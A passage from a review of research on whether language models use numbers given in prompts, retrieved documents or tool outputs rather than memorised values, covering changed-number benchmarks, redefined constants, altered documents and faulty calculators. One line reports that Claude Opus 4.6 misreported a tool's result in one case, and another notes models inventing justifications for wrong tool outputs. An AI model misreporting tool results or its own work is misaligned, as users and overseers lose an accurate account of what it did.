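Changing only the names kept most models' scores near the originals, while changing the numbers lowered them further. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that some test questions had leaked into the training data and, more broadly, that the models were reproducing solution steps from their training instead of reasoning. Small open models had the largest drops in this table. GPT-4o's score hardly changed, and o1-mini, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, did slightly better on the variants.

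Mirzadeh and colleagues compared the 50 variant scores with the original score as though the original were known exactly. But each model answered each original question only once, and a score of 87 out of 100 has a standard error of about √(0.87 × 0.13 / 100), or 3.4 points. Desi Ivanova, Ilija Ilievski and Momchil Konstantinov argued in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (2025) for a test that allows for error in both scores. Mirzadeh and colleagues defend their assumptions but concede that their results are not statistically significant under the alternative ones.

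The paper also emphasized how widely scores varied from one set of variants to the next. For Gemma 2 9B, the standard deviation was 3 points. If a model had an independent 79% chance of getting each of 100 questions right, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 4 points. So we should expect that variation from a model that gets a fifth of the questions wrong, and we can learn little from it about why the model gets them wrong.

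### Remembered answers or harder arithmetic

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the experiment on 20 of the open models. Their statistical model compares each original question with its own variants and accounts for some questions being harder than others. Only 8 of the 20 models showed a significant change in accuracy. The count is not corrected for testing 20 models, so about one of the eight could be a false alarm.

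They also found that the new numbers were larger. Mirzadeh and colleagues had looked mainly at the number of digits in the answers and judged that the range had not grown significantly. Długosz and colleagues looked at the whole numbers in the questions and found a clear shift towards larger values (p < 0.001). To measure the load on a model's arithmetic, they added up the base-10 logarithms of those numbers:

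γ = log₁₀ n₁ + log₁₀ n₂ + …

γ is about 1.5 for Fabian's original shopping trip, which uses the numbers 5, 3, 2 and 1, and about 6 for the version with 47, 56, 38 and 9. Someone who gets the second version wrong may simply have multiplied 47 by 38 incorrectly.

When Długosz and colleagues took γ into account, the difference between originals and variants was no longer significant in four of the eight models. This removes much of the case for recall in those four, though it doesn't prove that the difference was zero. They also had all eight models answer with a short Python program, so that the models didn't have to do the arithmetic themselves. Larger numbers then no longer had a significant effect on any of the models.

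Phi-2's results fit the arithmetic explanation best. Its drop in accuracy survived two rewordings of the example solutions in the prompt but disappeared when it wrote programs. Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral are more likely to have relied on remembered material. Their drop appeared only with the original style of prompt, and the size of the numbers explained little or none of it. The researchers inferred by elimination that patterns learned in training caused it, but a model can remember a pattern of solution steps without remembering the answer.

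Yang, Yamada and Tokunaga took a more direct approach by sorting the wrong solutions by type of error. They made 250 templates from the training portion of GSM8K, which models are especially likely to have learned from. For each template, they drew 1,000 sets of numbers from 1 to 99 and another 1,000 from 1 to 9,999. A second language model rewrote each wrong solution with the template's letters in place of numbers. If the rewritten solution gave the correct formula, such as xz + (z − p)y, they called the mistake a calculation error, and otherwise a reasoning error. In a preliminary check, the rewriting worked about 90% of the time.

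| | Original numbers | 1 to 99 | 1 to 9,999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B | 97.2% | 88.8% | 52.1% |
| Calculation errors, average of six models | 3.3% | 17.9% | 44.8% |
| Reasoning errors, average of six models | 9.9% | 14.1% | 19.2% |

Most of the extra mistakes were in calculation, as you would expect from harder arithmetic. Reasoning errors also roughly doubled between the first column and the last, so harder arithmetic doesn't explain all the extra mistakes. But neither category separates remembered answers from other errors. A solution that set up Fabian's new sum correctly and then gave $13 would count as a calculation error, and so would one that gave $3,400.

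None of these studies reports how often a model's wrong answer was the correct answer to the original problem. Mirzadeh and colleagues give accuracies, Długosz and colleagues analyse them more carefully, and Yang, Yamada and Tokunaga add the two types of error. *MatheMagic* comes closer by counting answers that fit ordinary arithmetic after the rules have changed, and the weaker models it tested kept giving such answers even after many worked examples. These answers show that the models were using a remembered rule, but not that they had remembered the answer to a particular problem.

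The missing count, of replies that match the original answer, would be easy to make because every template comes with that answer. It would need a baseline, since small numbers such as 13 turn up by chance. A tester could get one by checking how often the same replies match the original answer to a different question. If 6% of replies match the original answer to their own question and 1% match the answer to another, recall is a reasonable explanation for about 5 percentage points of the drop.

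### Running a model's program on new values

A program is a more useful answer to the tester than a single number, because she can run it on as many values as she likes without going back to the model. Suppose the student asks for a function that takes g and t and returns the distance an object falls. The table shows what three possible functions would return, in metres.

| What the function calculates | g = 9.8, t = 3 | g = 6.3, t = 3 | g = 6.3, t = 4 |
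|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 × g × t² | 44.1 | 28.35 | 50.4 |
| 4.9 × t² | 44.1 | 44.1 | 78.4 |
| Always 44.1 | 44.1 | 44.1 | 44.1 |

The second function contains a hard-coded number, which is fixed in the program instead of being left as an input. Searching the text for "9.8" would miss it because the model has already halved it to 4.9. Running the function with a new g reveals it, since the output doesn't change. The program does the same thing every time on the same inputs, so there is normally no noise baseline to subtract. Its output is also the answer, so there is no question of whether the written steps affected the answer.

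To tell whether the 4.9 came from the question's g or a remembered one, the tester has to ask for a second program with g given as 5, because rerunning the original function can't show this. If the new program calculates 2.5 × t², the model took g from the question and merely simplified too early. If it still calculates 4.9 × t², the 5 had no influence on that part of the program.

The format of the request also matters. Długosz and colleagues asked for functions that take no inputs and define the problem's numbers in the code. Every number in such a function is therefore correctly hard-coded, and a tester would have to edit the values before rerunning it.

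In *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*, Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026) had models write programs to solve problems in atmospheric science. They collected 436 problems from 13 textbooks. For each of the 346 problems that allowed it, they made five versions with different numbers, giving 1,730 new versions. Answers within 5% of the true value counted as correct. Excluding two specialised climate models that scored close to zero, accuracy on the original problems ranged from 41.1% for Qwen-2.5-72B to 97.6% for GPT-5.5 with reasoning switched on.

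None of the models did significantly worse with the new numbers. A memorised textbook answer would be wrong for most new versions, so recalling finished answers can't explain much of these scores. Ran and colleagues call the result a "bounded null" because they can't rule out a small advantage for familiar problems. With 346 problems and an accuracy of 41%, the standard error is about 2.6 points, so a difference of a few points could easily go undetected in the weaker models.

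This evidence comes from asking models again with new numbers, not from rerunning a program that a model has already written. The paper mentions a "perturbation faithfulness audit", but as one of the checks that a problem had to pass before entering the collection. It doesn't show that rerunning programs caught models with hard-coded numbers. The paper also reports that models sometimes claimed to use the right parameter while using another. A program makes this kind of mismatch easier to find because the value it uses can be read in the code.

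A more persistent problem in the same study was that even strong models often used a remembered standard method where the conditions of the question ruled it out. Changing numbers alone rarely exposes this, because the old method still works on the new values, and a model that has memorised it can pass every version. *MATH-Perturb* (2025) therefore also edited competition-style problems so that they needed a different, harder method. Its case studies found forms of memorisation subtler than word-for-word recall.

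### Competition problems and reasoning models

Yao, Cheng and Tan (2025), in *VAR-MATH*, made templates from problems in the 2023 AMC and the 2024 and 2025 AIME, which are American math competitions for school students. One problem is to find the area of the region where ||x| − 1| + ||y| − 1| ≤ 1, and the template replaces each 1 with a. They tested models on up to five versions of each problem. The loose score is the average accuracy over all the versions, while the strict score gives credit for a problem only if the model solves every version.

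The headline results use the strict score. On the AMC problems, six models with 7 billion weights lost an average of 47.9% of their original scores. But the strict score falls even for a model that has memorized nothing. If a model has a 0.9 probability of solving each version and its mistakes are independent, it has a probability of 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, of solving all five. On the loose score, which is the fair comparison with a single original question, the same six models lost about 15% on average.

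| Model | Original AMC | Loose | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-MATH-7B | 36.9 | 22.7 | 2.0 |
| Light-R1-7B-DS | 78.6 | 75.8 | 54.9 |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | 92.3 | 85.7 | 69.8 |

Light-R1's loose score is within the noise of its original score, while its strict score makes it look as though it lost a third of its ability. The strict score does show that Light-R1's failures cluster in particular problems, and that it solves others almost regardless of the numbers. If it got each version right independently 75.8% of the time, it would solve all five versions of only about 25% of problems, far below the 54.9% it actually solved.

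Qwen2.5-MATH-7B lost far more on the loose score, and recall could explain the drop. Harder arithmetic could too, although Yao and colleagues tried to keep the difficulty the same. Both of their scores count correct answers, so neither can distinguish between these explanations. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-0528 solved all the original AMC problems and scored 96.4 on the strict measure, so there was little drop to explain.

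Recalled final answers, then, no longer look like a serious explanation for the strongest models' scores on school word problems and textbook calculations. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) reran the questions with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 and likewise concludes that the 2024 findings don't describe current frontier models, though most of its evidence concerns irrelevant additions to the questions. Recall remains a possible explanation for the weaker open models' scores, because nobody has separated their remembered answers from their arithmetic mistakes.

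There is less evidence on changed numbers for olympiad problems. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection, still being built, of 180 problems, half of them previously unpublished. For each problem, a short program computes the correct answer from the problem's numbers. In one geometry problem, the program takes the lengths of a triangle's three sides. The construction only works if one side is less than half as long as another, so choosing the lengths at random would often produce a problem with no valid answer.

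Štefánik and colleagues' examples of failure come from edits other than changing the numbers. Rewording the triangle problem lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy from 100% to 60%, and adding typing errors to another problem lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 60% to 30%. They picked these cases to show that large drops can occur, so the drops aren't typical. But because rewording alone can lower a frontier model's accuracy on one olympiad problem by 40 points, a similar drop after a change of numbers would be weak evidence that the model had remembered the old answer.

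## Experiments that set a supplied number against the model's own

Apples can cost any price, so $38 a kilogram for Fabian's doesn't conflict with anything a model has learned. But the model already has its own value for π or the maximum dose of a drug. To test whether a model uses the supplied number or its own, researchers have redefined constants, altered documents and made tools return wrong results.

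### Redefined constants

The Inverse Scaling Prize was a public contest to find tasks that language models do worse at as they get larger. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the 11 winning entries. One entry, Redefine, gives a model prompts such as "Redefine π as 462" and then asks for the first digit of π. The model chooses between 4, which follows from the new value, and 3, which follows from the usual one. The task has 1,244 examples like this. People who checked a sample agreed with the intended answer every time.

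In every family of models, the smallest model scored above the 50% expected from guessing, and the largest scored lower than the smallest. In more than half of the families, the largest model scored 50% or less. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that larger models rely more on what they learned in training, so a conflicting prompt influences them less.

With only two options, every answer counts as either follow or keep. A model that could not process redefinitions but favoured the most recent text in its input would also choose 4, so the small models' better scores may not mean they were better at using the new value. All of these models are several generations old.

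Stringli and colleagues extended the task to calculations and to 19 newer models, using 15 constants and 16 units of measure. They gave each constant three new values: one close to the real value, one very far from it, and one that was unrealistic and usually negative. For example, they changed the speed of light from about 3 × 10⁸ m/s to 2.3 × 10⁸, 10, and −4 × 10⁸. They also swapped constants for others of similar size (π for the golden ratio, about 1.6) and of very different size (π for Planck's constant, about 6.6 × 10⁻³⁴).

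Each redefinition came with three questions. The easiest usually asked for the constant's first digit, the next required one calculation, and the hardest required several steps. The questions about redefined units were similar. For example, if a minute is redefined as 100 seconds, a stopwatch that runs for three and a half minutes counts 350 seconds, but a model that uses the usual 60 seconds will answer 210.

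Stringli and colleagues call an answer "anchored" if it was correct before the redefinition and is wrong after it, such as 3 for the first digit of π when π is redefined as 100. They count answers that use the new value as correct, and all other answers, including blanks and refusals, as completely wrong. The share of anchored answers is a keep rate. The table gives results for the hardest questions when models wrote their own answers instead of choosing from a list.

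| Model | Correct before redefinition | Anchored after an unrealistic value | Anchored after a swap of very different constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 53% | 13% | 20% |
| Llama 70B | 80% | 13% | 33% |
| Llama 405B | 73% | 27% | 53% |
| Mistral 7B | 33% | 27% | 27% |
| Mistral Large | 53% | 53% | 73% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87% | 13% | 60% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 93% | 13% | 40% |

With 15 constants, each question is worth 6.7 percentage points, so the three Llama models gave 3, 5 and 8 anchored answers after swaps. If we treat the smallest and largest models' answers as separate samples, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in eight (p ≈ 0.13).

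Stringli and colleagues conclude that larger models are more likely to give the memorized answer after a redefinition. The same trend appears in the Mistral family and with other prompts, so it is probably real for these models. But it doesn't show that larger models are worse at using a supplied number, because they also gave more correct answers after redefinition. Both rates can rise together if fewer answers are completely wrong, meaning neither memorized nor correct. Refusals made up 56% of Llama 8B's completely wrong answers on average, compared with about 1% for Llama 405B. A model also can't revert to an answer it hasn't memorized, and Llama 8B answered only 8 of the 15 questions correctly before redefinition.

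The swaps are also a problem because they set one remembered number against another. "Redefine π as Planck's constant" contains no number, so the model has to remember Planck's constant to follow the instruction. Assigning a value is much closer to a changed-value test, and models usually gave fewer anchored answers when a value was assigned. On questions that needed only one calculation, none of the three Llama models gave an anchored answer when the assigned value was unrealistic.

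Some of the hardest questions are as debatable as the one about the Earth's surface area. For example, one redefines √2 and asks for the diagonal of a square with sides of 5. Redefining √2 doesn't change the length of the diagonal, which is about 7.07.

When the models chose from a list of answers, anchoring after swaps rose to 73% for Llama 70B and 93% for Llama 405B. The list included the usual answer, so the models no longer had to remember it. Asking models to reason step by step didn't prevent anchoring, and worked examples helped more often. For the average model, the best and worst types of prompt differed by about 16 points, or two to three questions. More examples don't always help. In *MatheMagic*, adding examples of altered rules at first made Qwen2.5 7B fall back on ordinary arithmetic less often, but this improvement later reversed.

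There is little evidence on how reasoning models handle redefined constants. Stringli and colleagues found that extended thinking in Claude 3.7 Sonnet reduced anchoring only slightly, and only in some cases. *Code over Words* (2026) studied a related problem in Baba Is You, a puzzle game whose rules can change to make lava safe, for example. Larger models sometimes did worse than smaller ones when the rules contradicted what they had learned, but writing the rules as program code reversed the trend. This suggests that size alone doesn't determine whether a model can set aside what it has learned, although the game doesn't test numbers.

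### Altered documents

A chatbot that searches the web has to answer from pages that may be wrong. For *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) collected 1,294 questions about drug doses, Olympic records, news, dates, names and places, each with a document containing the answer. They first asked each question without the document to find the model's own answer. Then they altered the answer in the document and asked again with the document included. For doses, records and news figures, they multiplied the true value by ten factors between 0.1 and 10. They moved years by up to a century and replaced names with increasingly silly ones.

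The table covers cases in which the model's own answer was right and the document's was wrong.

| Model | Followed the document | Kept its own answer | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 63% | 24% | 14% |
| GPT-4o | 61% | 33% | 7% |
| Llama 3 | 53% | 21% | 26% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 49% | 39% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40% | 44% | 16% |
| Claude Opus | 31% | 59% | 10% |

These rates cover names and places as well as numbers. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 both had a memorization ratio of about 0.28, but Llama 3's answers matched neither source almost twice as often as GPT-3.5's.

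GPT-4o took the document's answer 90% of the time when the document was right and the model's own answer was wrong, compared with 61% when the document was wrong. One reason is that many of the wrong values were implausible. For example, the question about olanzapine, an antipsychotic drug, asks for the maximum daily dose for treating agitation in adults. The reference answer is 30 mg, and GPT-4o answered 20 mg without a document.

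| Dose in the document | GPT-4o's answer |
|---|---|
| 3 mg | 20 mg |
| 12 mg | 20 mg |
| 30 mg (the reference answer) | 30 mg |
| 45 mg | 45 mg |
| 300 mg | 20 mg |

A tester who tried only 45 mg would conclude that GPT-4o takes its number from the document, but one who tried only 300 mg would conclude that it uses its own. This is the same route switching as in the falling-object example, this time in a real model's answers. A follow rate such as 61% therefore applies only to the mix of changes the researchers chose. It would probably have been higher if fewer of those changes had been by a factor of 10.

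Distance from GPT-4o's own answer of 20 mg doesn't fully explain which doses it accepted. The model rejected 12 mg and accepted 45 mg, even though 12 is closer to 20 both in milligrams and as a ratio. GPT-4o may have learned that patients take 20 mg a day, which would contradict a maximum of 12 mg but not one of 45 mg. The result could also be due to chance, since the example shows only one answer for each dose.

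Distance still mattered across the whole collection. For changes of the same size, Claude Opus adopted wrong values 30% less often than GPT-4o. Models also switched to the document's answer less often when they had given their own answer a higher probability beforehand. In the steepest case, each extra 10 points of probability reduced switching by about 4.5 points. The number a model uses can also depend on text that the tester never changed. In another run, Wu and colleagues added four related documents to each prompt, and GPT-4o's rate of following the wrong value fell from 58% to 38%.

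### Newer work on documents and memory

The size of a change to a number and the plausibility of the result are easy to confuse because they often vary together. *When to Trust Context* (2025) gives the example of an Iranian village census from 2006. Changing the year to 1966 gives a false but possible date, while changing it to 2106 gives a date in the future. *Task Matters* (2025) varies plausibility separately, using a language model to write passages that contradict the tested model's knowledge, some plausible and others at odds with common sense or basic logic. A tester could do the same with numbers by choosing two wrong values equally far from the true one, only one of which is possible.

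*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) compares facts that stay fixed with facts that change over time or that people dispute. Documents influenced models' answers least when the facts were changeable, and changeability predicted this resistance better than how well known a fact was. This makes it harder to update a model by supplying a document when a price or a population has changed since its training.

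Changing only some of the facts in a document can make it inconsistent. *MemoReason* (2026) replaced a growing share of the names in documents with invented ones and tested whether models could still reason about the contents. For all the models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, accuracy fell as the share rose towards 50%, then partly recovered as it approached 100%. The paper attributes the dip to the remaining original names, because the altered document contradicted what the models knew about them. A changed-value test typically alters one number in a familiar setting, so it may also produce such a conflict. Moving the whole problem to an unnamed planet avoids the conflict.

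In some tasks, a conflict between the input and what the model knows has little effect. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) had models write text from structured data about Czech and Slovak topics, some of it true and some deliberately false. Another language model, Kimi K3, rated the results from 1 to 5, and the false data lowered the rating by 0.05 points. A different judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview, found an effect three to four times as large, though still at most 0.2 points. The measured effect can therefore depend heavily on the judge. Tests that compare a model's number with predicted values don't need a judge.

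Some evidence also suggests that the size of the conflict changes what happens inside the network. Attention heads are components that carry information from one part of the text to another, and earlier work had labelled some as favouring the prompt and others as favouring memory. According to *Memory vs. Context?* (2026), Li and colleagues (2025) found that these heads can switch roles when the degree of conflict changes slightly.

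### Altered figures in fact-checking

Fact-checking compares a number stated in a claim with one stated in the evidence. In *NumPert*, Aarnes and Setty (2025) altered the numbers in claims that fact-checkers had already investigated and left the evidence unchanged. If 100,000 in a true claim is changed to 423,823, a model that compares the number in the claim with the one in the evidence should now label the claim false.

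Models already call some unaltered true claims false, so the relevant measure is the increase in "false" verdicts after the change. The table gives the approximate share of "false" verdicts for prompts without examples.

| Model | True claim, unaltered | Number replaced at random | Minus sign added to a percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13% | 91% | 63% |
| GPT-4o | 20% | 91% | 47% |
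| GPT-5 | 24% | 89% | 33% |
| o3 | 24% | 89% | 25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with thinking | 28% | 90% | 59% |

All five models responded strongly to a random number. The minus sign made almost no difference to o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI. GPT-5's increase of 9 points is within the margin of error because this test had only 51 claims. Weaker models had more trouble detecting a smaller change. When Aarnes and Setty raised the number by 10% and wrote it in words, GPT-5 rejected 86% of the claims and GPT-4o-mini rejected 57%. Some of that difference may come from the change in format.

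Aarnes and Setty also read the reasoning of Qwen3 32B and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Both models often treated the minus sign as a typing error or a misplaced hyphen. If that reasoning is faithful, the models processed the sign and then discounted it, rather than overlooking it.

Adding examples of altered claims to the prompt made the models stricter. Gemini labeled 88% of claims with minus signs false, up from 59%, but it also labeled 37% of the unaltered true claims false, up from 28%. One model had described the difference between a claim of $330,000 and evidence of $300,000 as minor, but with the examples it described the difference as significant. The examples therefore changed how large a difference the models accepted, as well as how carefully they treated minus signs.

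### Tools that return a wrong number

A model can often check a calculator's result by doing the arithmetic itself. The tool's number then competes with one that the model works out, and memory may play little part. Sun, Min and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Tools Fail* by giving models 300 arithmetic problems, such as 9 × (20 + 7), each with a wrong result from a supposed calculator. They made the results wrong by changing a digit, changing the number's size or reversing its sign, so (2 + 3) × 5 might come back as 21, 205 or −25.

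They also tried adding a warning that the tool was sometimes wrong and that the model should check the tool's output. The table gives the share of correct answers when models reasoned step by step.

| Model | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Command-R | 29% | 42% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46% | 81% |
| Command-R+ | 60% | 84% |
| GPT-4 | 86% | 89% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 93% | 95% |

When the models failed, they tended to copy the calculator's wrong result and invent a justification for it. GPT-3.5 could clearly do many of these sums, because its accuracy rose by 35 points without any help with the arithmetic. So an answer that matches the tool's number shows that the model followed the tool, but the model may still have had a number of its own.

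In a second experiment, the models only had to accept or reject the calculator's result, and half of the results were correct. GPT-4 made the right choice more than 90% of the time. The larger models rejected most of the wrong results even for sums that they couldn't solve themselves. The number of characters changed predicted rejection much better than the size of the change in value. Replacing 123 with 119 changes two characters and the value by 4, while replacing it with −123 adds one character and changes the value by 246. A tester who varies the size of a change should therefore record both measures. Models rejected far fewer wrong results when the correct answer was above a million.

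Sun and colleagues found that models relied on a tool too much, but more recent models sometimes rely on one too little. *When to Trust Tools?* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) studied open reasoning models that write and run Python programs while solving maths problems. One problem was to find the square of the smallest distance from the origin to the curve y = ½x² − 9. The program correctly returned 17, but the model answered 18, which it had already reached by its own reasoning.

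They used another language model to review more than 32,000 solutions and found that the reasoning contradicted the tool's output in 40–60% of the wrong ones. In over half of these conflicts, the model being tested followed its own reasoning. Cases like the 17 and 18, in which the model ignored a correct result, made up at least 15% of errors for every model and set of problems they examined.

Xu and colleagues studied conflicts that arose naturally and didn't alter any results, so this is not a changed-value test. Such conflicts may be more common on hard problems, where both the reasoning and the program are more likely to go wrong. The percentages cover only wrong answers, so they don't measure how often the models ignored tools overall. The researchers also measured the model's confidence in the program it had written, then told it to accept the result if confidence was high and to think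 again if it was low. This raised average accuracy by 4.1 to 7.5 percentage points, depending on the model. Since the accuracy rose with the same programs, the models had been making poor use of their tools.

*When Tools Lie* (2026) is the study closest to a changed-value test. In it, a hidden program replaces a tool's result with a wrong one. The program corrupts at most one result in each run, so the model can recover by repeating the calculation or checking it another way. The reported results use only 31 problems, so each problem changes a score by about 3 percentage points. The paper excludes 27 runs in which the model never called the tool that the program was due to corrupt. The model's final answers were all correct in those runs, so someone who looked only at the answers would have concluded that it had resisted a wrong number, when it had never received one.

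A model that receives a tool's result may still misreport it, as Claude Opus 4.6 did in one case (discussed later with the other production models).

### When ignoring a number is good judgement

A doctor who reads that the maximum dose of olanzapine is 300 mg should suspect a misplaced decimal point. If GPT-4o did the same, its answer of 20 mg reflects sensible caution and should not be counted as a failure to use the document. Stringli and colleagues partly accept this objection. They describe refusing a redefinition as a form of robustness, since someone could use a false definition to mislead a model.

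The objection is much stronger for some experiments than for others. "Redefine π as 462" is a clear instruction, so the correct first digit is 4, however odd the value is. The standard prompt in ClashEval tells the model to use the retrieved text to answer the question, which could mean "report what the text says" or "find the true answer with the text's help". These lead to different answers when the text is wrong.

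Clearer instructions can tell the model whether the tester wants the supplied number or its own. Wu and colleagues gave GPT-4 a strict prompt, which told it to use only the document, and a loose one, which told it to use reasonable judgement based on what it knew. With the loose prompt, GPT-4 took the document's answer less often, and its choice depended more on how confident it was in its own answer. So at least some of its resistance to documents depended on what the instructions seemed to require.

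A tester could also ask what number the document gives. The table shows the answers, in mg, that four imaginary models would produce if the document gave 300 mg and they had memorized 20 mg.

| What the model does | "Use your judgement" | "Use only the document" | "What dose does the document give?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts whatever it reads | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Reads 300 and rejects it as implausible | 20 | 300 | 300 |
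| Reads 300 but can't set aside its remembered number | 20 | 20 | 300 |
| Doesn't take in the 300 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The first instruction alone can't distinguish the last three models. If a model still answers 20 mg under the strict instruction, it has failed to follow that instruction, although a cautious company might prefer that failure for drug doses. The instructions also change the prompt, so the results can't fully explain the original answer. An instruction to use only the document might make a model attend to a number it would otherwise have skipped.

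Even if a model is exercising judgement, it may judge poorly. Another ClashEval question asks for the men's Olympic record in 10,000-metre speed skating. GPT-4o rejected a document's figure of 4.904 seconds but accepted 19.618 seconds, which would require skating faster than sound. (The benchmark's reference answer, 49.45 seconds, is also impossible.) For olanzapine, the model rejected a dose of 300 mg but accepted 45 mg, which is 50% above the reference maximum. This kind of judgement catches obvious errors but misses those that a human reader is also likely to miss.

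Tests should also measure how often a model rejects correct numbers, because a model that rejected every number would look careful if all the numbers in the test were wrong. Sun and colleagues included 300 correct calculator results for this reason. With warnings, the smaller models rejected more results, including many correct ones. *When Tools Lie* also measures how often models flag a valid result as wrong.

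*Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) applies the same idea to questions whose stated values contradict each other, pairing each flawed problem with a consistent twin. In one flawed problem, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 set aside a conflicting gauge value and solved the rest. That can be a reasonable way to repair a bad question if the model tells the user it has done so. In its structured replies, Fable 5.1 explained why it had set the gauge value aside for one version of the problem but not for another.

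## Experiments with numbers that should not matter

Some numbers in a problem have no bearing on the answer, such as the floor area of a laboratory in a question about the energy of an object moving through it. They differ from a gauge reading in an engineering problem, which is relevant even when a model has good reason to reject it. Researchers have used invariance tests to find out how often irrelevant numbers influence the answer anyway.

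### Physics problems with one irrelevant detail

*Confidence Without Cause*, the source of the earlier question about a track's wall temperature, describes DECOY, a collection of 155 families of physics problems. Each family has four prompts that differ in a single detail, and a computer algebra program certifies that this detail can't affect the answer. For example, kinetic energy is ½mv², where m is mass and v is speed, and the program confirms that floor area doesn't appear in the formula.

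In 35 families the detail is an unrelated quantity, such as the floor area. In 105 it is a quantity with the same units as the answer, such as the torque of a separate machine. The other 15 restate one quantity in different units, so 200 W becomes 0.2 kW or 200 J/s. Those numbers do determine the answer, but the quantity is the same in all four versions.

The researchers measured the probability p that a model gave to the correct answer. They compared the first prompt with the other three and took the largest drop:

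S = max (ln p₁ − ln pⱼ), for j = 2, 3, 4.

S is measured in nats. A drop of x nats divides the probability by eˣ, where e is about 2.718. The researchers called a family sensitive if S was at least 0.5 nats, meaning that the probability fell by a factor of at least about 1.65. A fall from 80% to 48.5% would be just enough.

In one family of problems, a 2 kg object moves at 6 m/s in a laboratory with a floor area of 10, 20, 40 or 80 m². Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct correctly gave the kinetic energy as 36 joules all four times, but the log-probability of that answer was 1.03 nats lower with 80 m² than with 10 m², so the probability was lower by a factor of 2.8.

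| Irrelevant detail | Families tested | Qwen sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated quantity | 35 | 34.3% |
| Quantity with the same units as the answer | 100 | 53.0% |
| Same quantity in other units | 5 | 100% |
| All | 140 | 50.0% |

Llama-3.1-8B was sensitive on 22.9% of the same 140 families. Both models were sensitive on 25 families, compared with the about 16 we would expect if their weaknesses were unrelated, so some problems seem to distract both models.

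The 50% figure is partly a result of how S is defined. S is the largest of three drops, so if the probabilities varied at random across the four prompts, three quarters of families would show a drop. The 0.5-nat threshold excludes the smallest drops, but the reported rates are not adjusted for a noise baseline.

The effects were largest when the irrelevant number nearly matched the answer. In one family of prompts, a 20 N force acts at 60° on a 0.4 m lever, which gives a torque of 0.4 × 20 × sin 60°, or 6.928 N·m. The prompt also gives the torque of a separate wrench in the next workshop.

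| Torque of the other wrench | Qwen's answer | Qwen's ln p | Llama's answer | Llama's ln p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 13.86 | −45.5 | 8 | −32.9 |
| 6.9 | 6.84 | −55.6 | 8 | −34.9 |
| 10 | 8 | −45.0 | 8 | −32.2 |
| 14 | 8 | −46.5 | 8 | −33.1 |

With 6.9 in the prompt, Qwen's probability for the correct answer fell by 10.03 nats, a factor of about 23,000. But it fell from roughly 2 × 10⁻²⁰ to 7 × 10⁻²⁵, so Qwen had almost no chance of writing "6.928 N*m" in either case. The prompt with the biggest drop also produced Qwen's best answer, 6.84, which is only 1.3% too low and would pass the 5% tolerance used in other studies.

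The drop may occur simply because "6.9" appears in the prompt. Once the model has written "6.9", it may assign a high probability to the number ending there, which would leave little for the remaining "28". Across 100 families, the irrelevant number's closeness to the answer had almost no correlation with the size of the drop (0.07), so the pattern comes from a few near-matches.

The researchers also trained a simple classifier to predict from Qwen's activations which families were sensitive. Given one sensitive and one stable family, it ranked the sensitive one higher 76% of the time. A classifier given only Qwen's uncertainty about its next token did so 73% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable. So an irrelevant number may have the most effect when the model is already unsure of its answer.

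To find which part of the model carried the influence, the researchers disabled four attention heads in layer 16 of Qwen's 28 layers. For 20 strongly sensitive families, they measured the recovery, which is the share of the original drop that disappeared. A recovery of 1 would leave no drop. The average was 1.87, so a drop of 2 nats would typically have become a rise of 1.74. Random changes of the same size recovered only 0.02, and disabling the heads hardly changed accuracy on 40 other families. This is good evidence that these heads carry the effect, and one of them accounted for nearly all of it.

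But the overshoot means that the irrelevant number still affected Qwen's output, pushing the probability the other way when the heads were disabled. The paper also reports an average of 0.97 after capping each family's recovery at 1, which hides the reversal. The same method had no reliable effect in Llama or in a reasoning model from DeepSeek.

### Irrelevant sentences in word problems

Sun, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness*, added whole sentences to problems from GSM8K and the 2025 AIME. In one example, Josh buys a house to repair and sell, and the added sentence is either "He keeps running to exercise" or "He runs 60 meters each sprint". The number of added sentences ranged from one to twice the number in the original problem. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K.

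| Model | Original | One sentence, no number | One sentence, number | Most sentences, no numbers | Most sentences, numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 97.4% | 97.0% | 95.7% | 96.7% | 93.9% |
| GPT-4o | 96.3% | 96.1% | 94.3% | 95.2% | 92.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 94.1% | 94.0% | 84.5% | 90.2% | 67.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 63.5% | 55.4% | 47.5% | 39.6% | 12.0% |

The sentences without numbers work as a baseline for the effect of adding text. Adding one sentence with a number lowered Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 9.6 points, while adding one without a number lowered it by 0.1. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because most of the sentences with numbers came from other GSM8K problems. They look much more like part of the question than the sentences without numbers, which were general facts about subjects such as physics and history. Deleting or changing the number in the same sentence would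 have isolated its effect better.

On the AIME problems, the longest additions without numbers lowered o3's accuracy from 88.7% to 84.7%, and the longest additions with numbers lowered it to 80.7%. The exam has only 30 problems, so this 4-point difference is about one problem.

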